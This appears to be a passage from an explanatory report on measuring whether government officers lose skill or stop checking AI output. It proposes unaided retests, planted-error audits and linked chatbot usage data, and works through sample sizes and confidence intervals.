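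Forty offices of 20 officers provide less information than 800 unconnected people, because colleagues share managers and habits. If 5% of the variation in skill lies between offices, the 800 officers provide only about as much information as 410 unconnected people. With half of the offices using the tool, the agency could reliably detect a skill loss of about 0.28 standard deviations. Detecting a smaller loss would require more offices or a skill test beforehand.

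Repeated tests without AI would show whether officers are losing skill. The agency could have them decide old files with known answers before the tool arrives and every six months afterwards, using different files of equal difficulty each time. Officers who did badly could practise for a week and then be retested, to distinguish those who were only out of practice from those who may need retraining. The International AI Safety Report mentions a related proposal for "reliance drills", in which employers check whether staff depend too heavily on AI. It also warns that working without AI gives up some of its benefits, and that staff may resist because they use AI for its convenience.

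A *planted-error audit* measures whether people still check. The agency inserts known mistakes into some summaries, counts how many the officers catch, and corrects the rest before any decision goes out. Airports similarly project images of fictional weapons onto baggage inspectors' screens. With 200 planted errors and a catch rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. A fall to 60% would be obvious, but reliably detecting a fall to 77% would take about 2,900 planted errors in each round. Officers who know about the audit may check more carefully than usual, which is good for claimants but means the audit overstates how many errors they normally catch.

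The agency would learn more from the two measures together than from either alone:

| Unaided decisions | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No large harm to skill or checking |
| Worse | Steady | Officers can still supervise the tool but would struggle in an outage |
| Steady | Fewer | Officers can still judge files but have stopped checking |
| Worse | Fewer | Officers are losing skill and over-relying on the tool |

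Outside a single workplace, researchers would also need companies' usage data. They could ask 10,000 volunteers for permission to link their chatbot records to a yearly test taken without AI. This would show whether scores fall faster among people who ask for complete answers than among those who ask for hints. The comparison wouldn't establish the cause, since people choose how they use a chatbot, but it would show researchers where an experiment is worth running. Companies could replace the text of conversations with categories before sharing the records, although an independent reviewer would have to check the categories. The UN panel similarly wants national statistical offices to get data from AI developers to track economic and social effects.

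All of these methods work better if the agency decides in advance how large a loss would matter. Suppose it chooses a fall of 5 percentage points in the share of decisions officers get right unaided. If the 95% confidence interval after two years runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 3, the agency can treat a harm of that size as absent. An interval from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 6 would be inconclusive, and the agency would have to test more officers.
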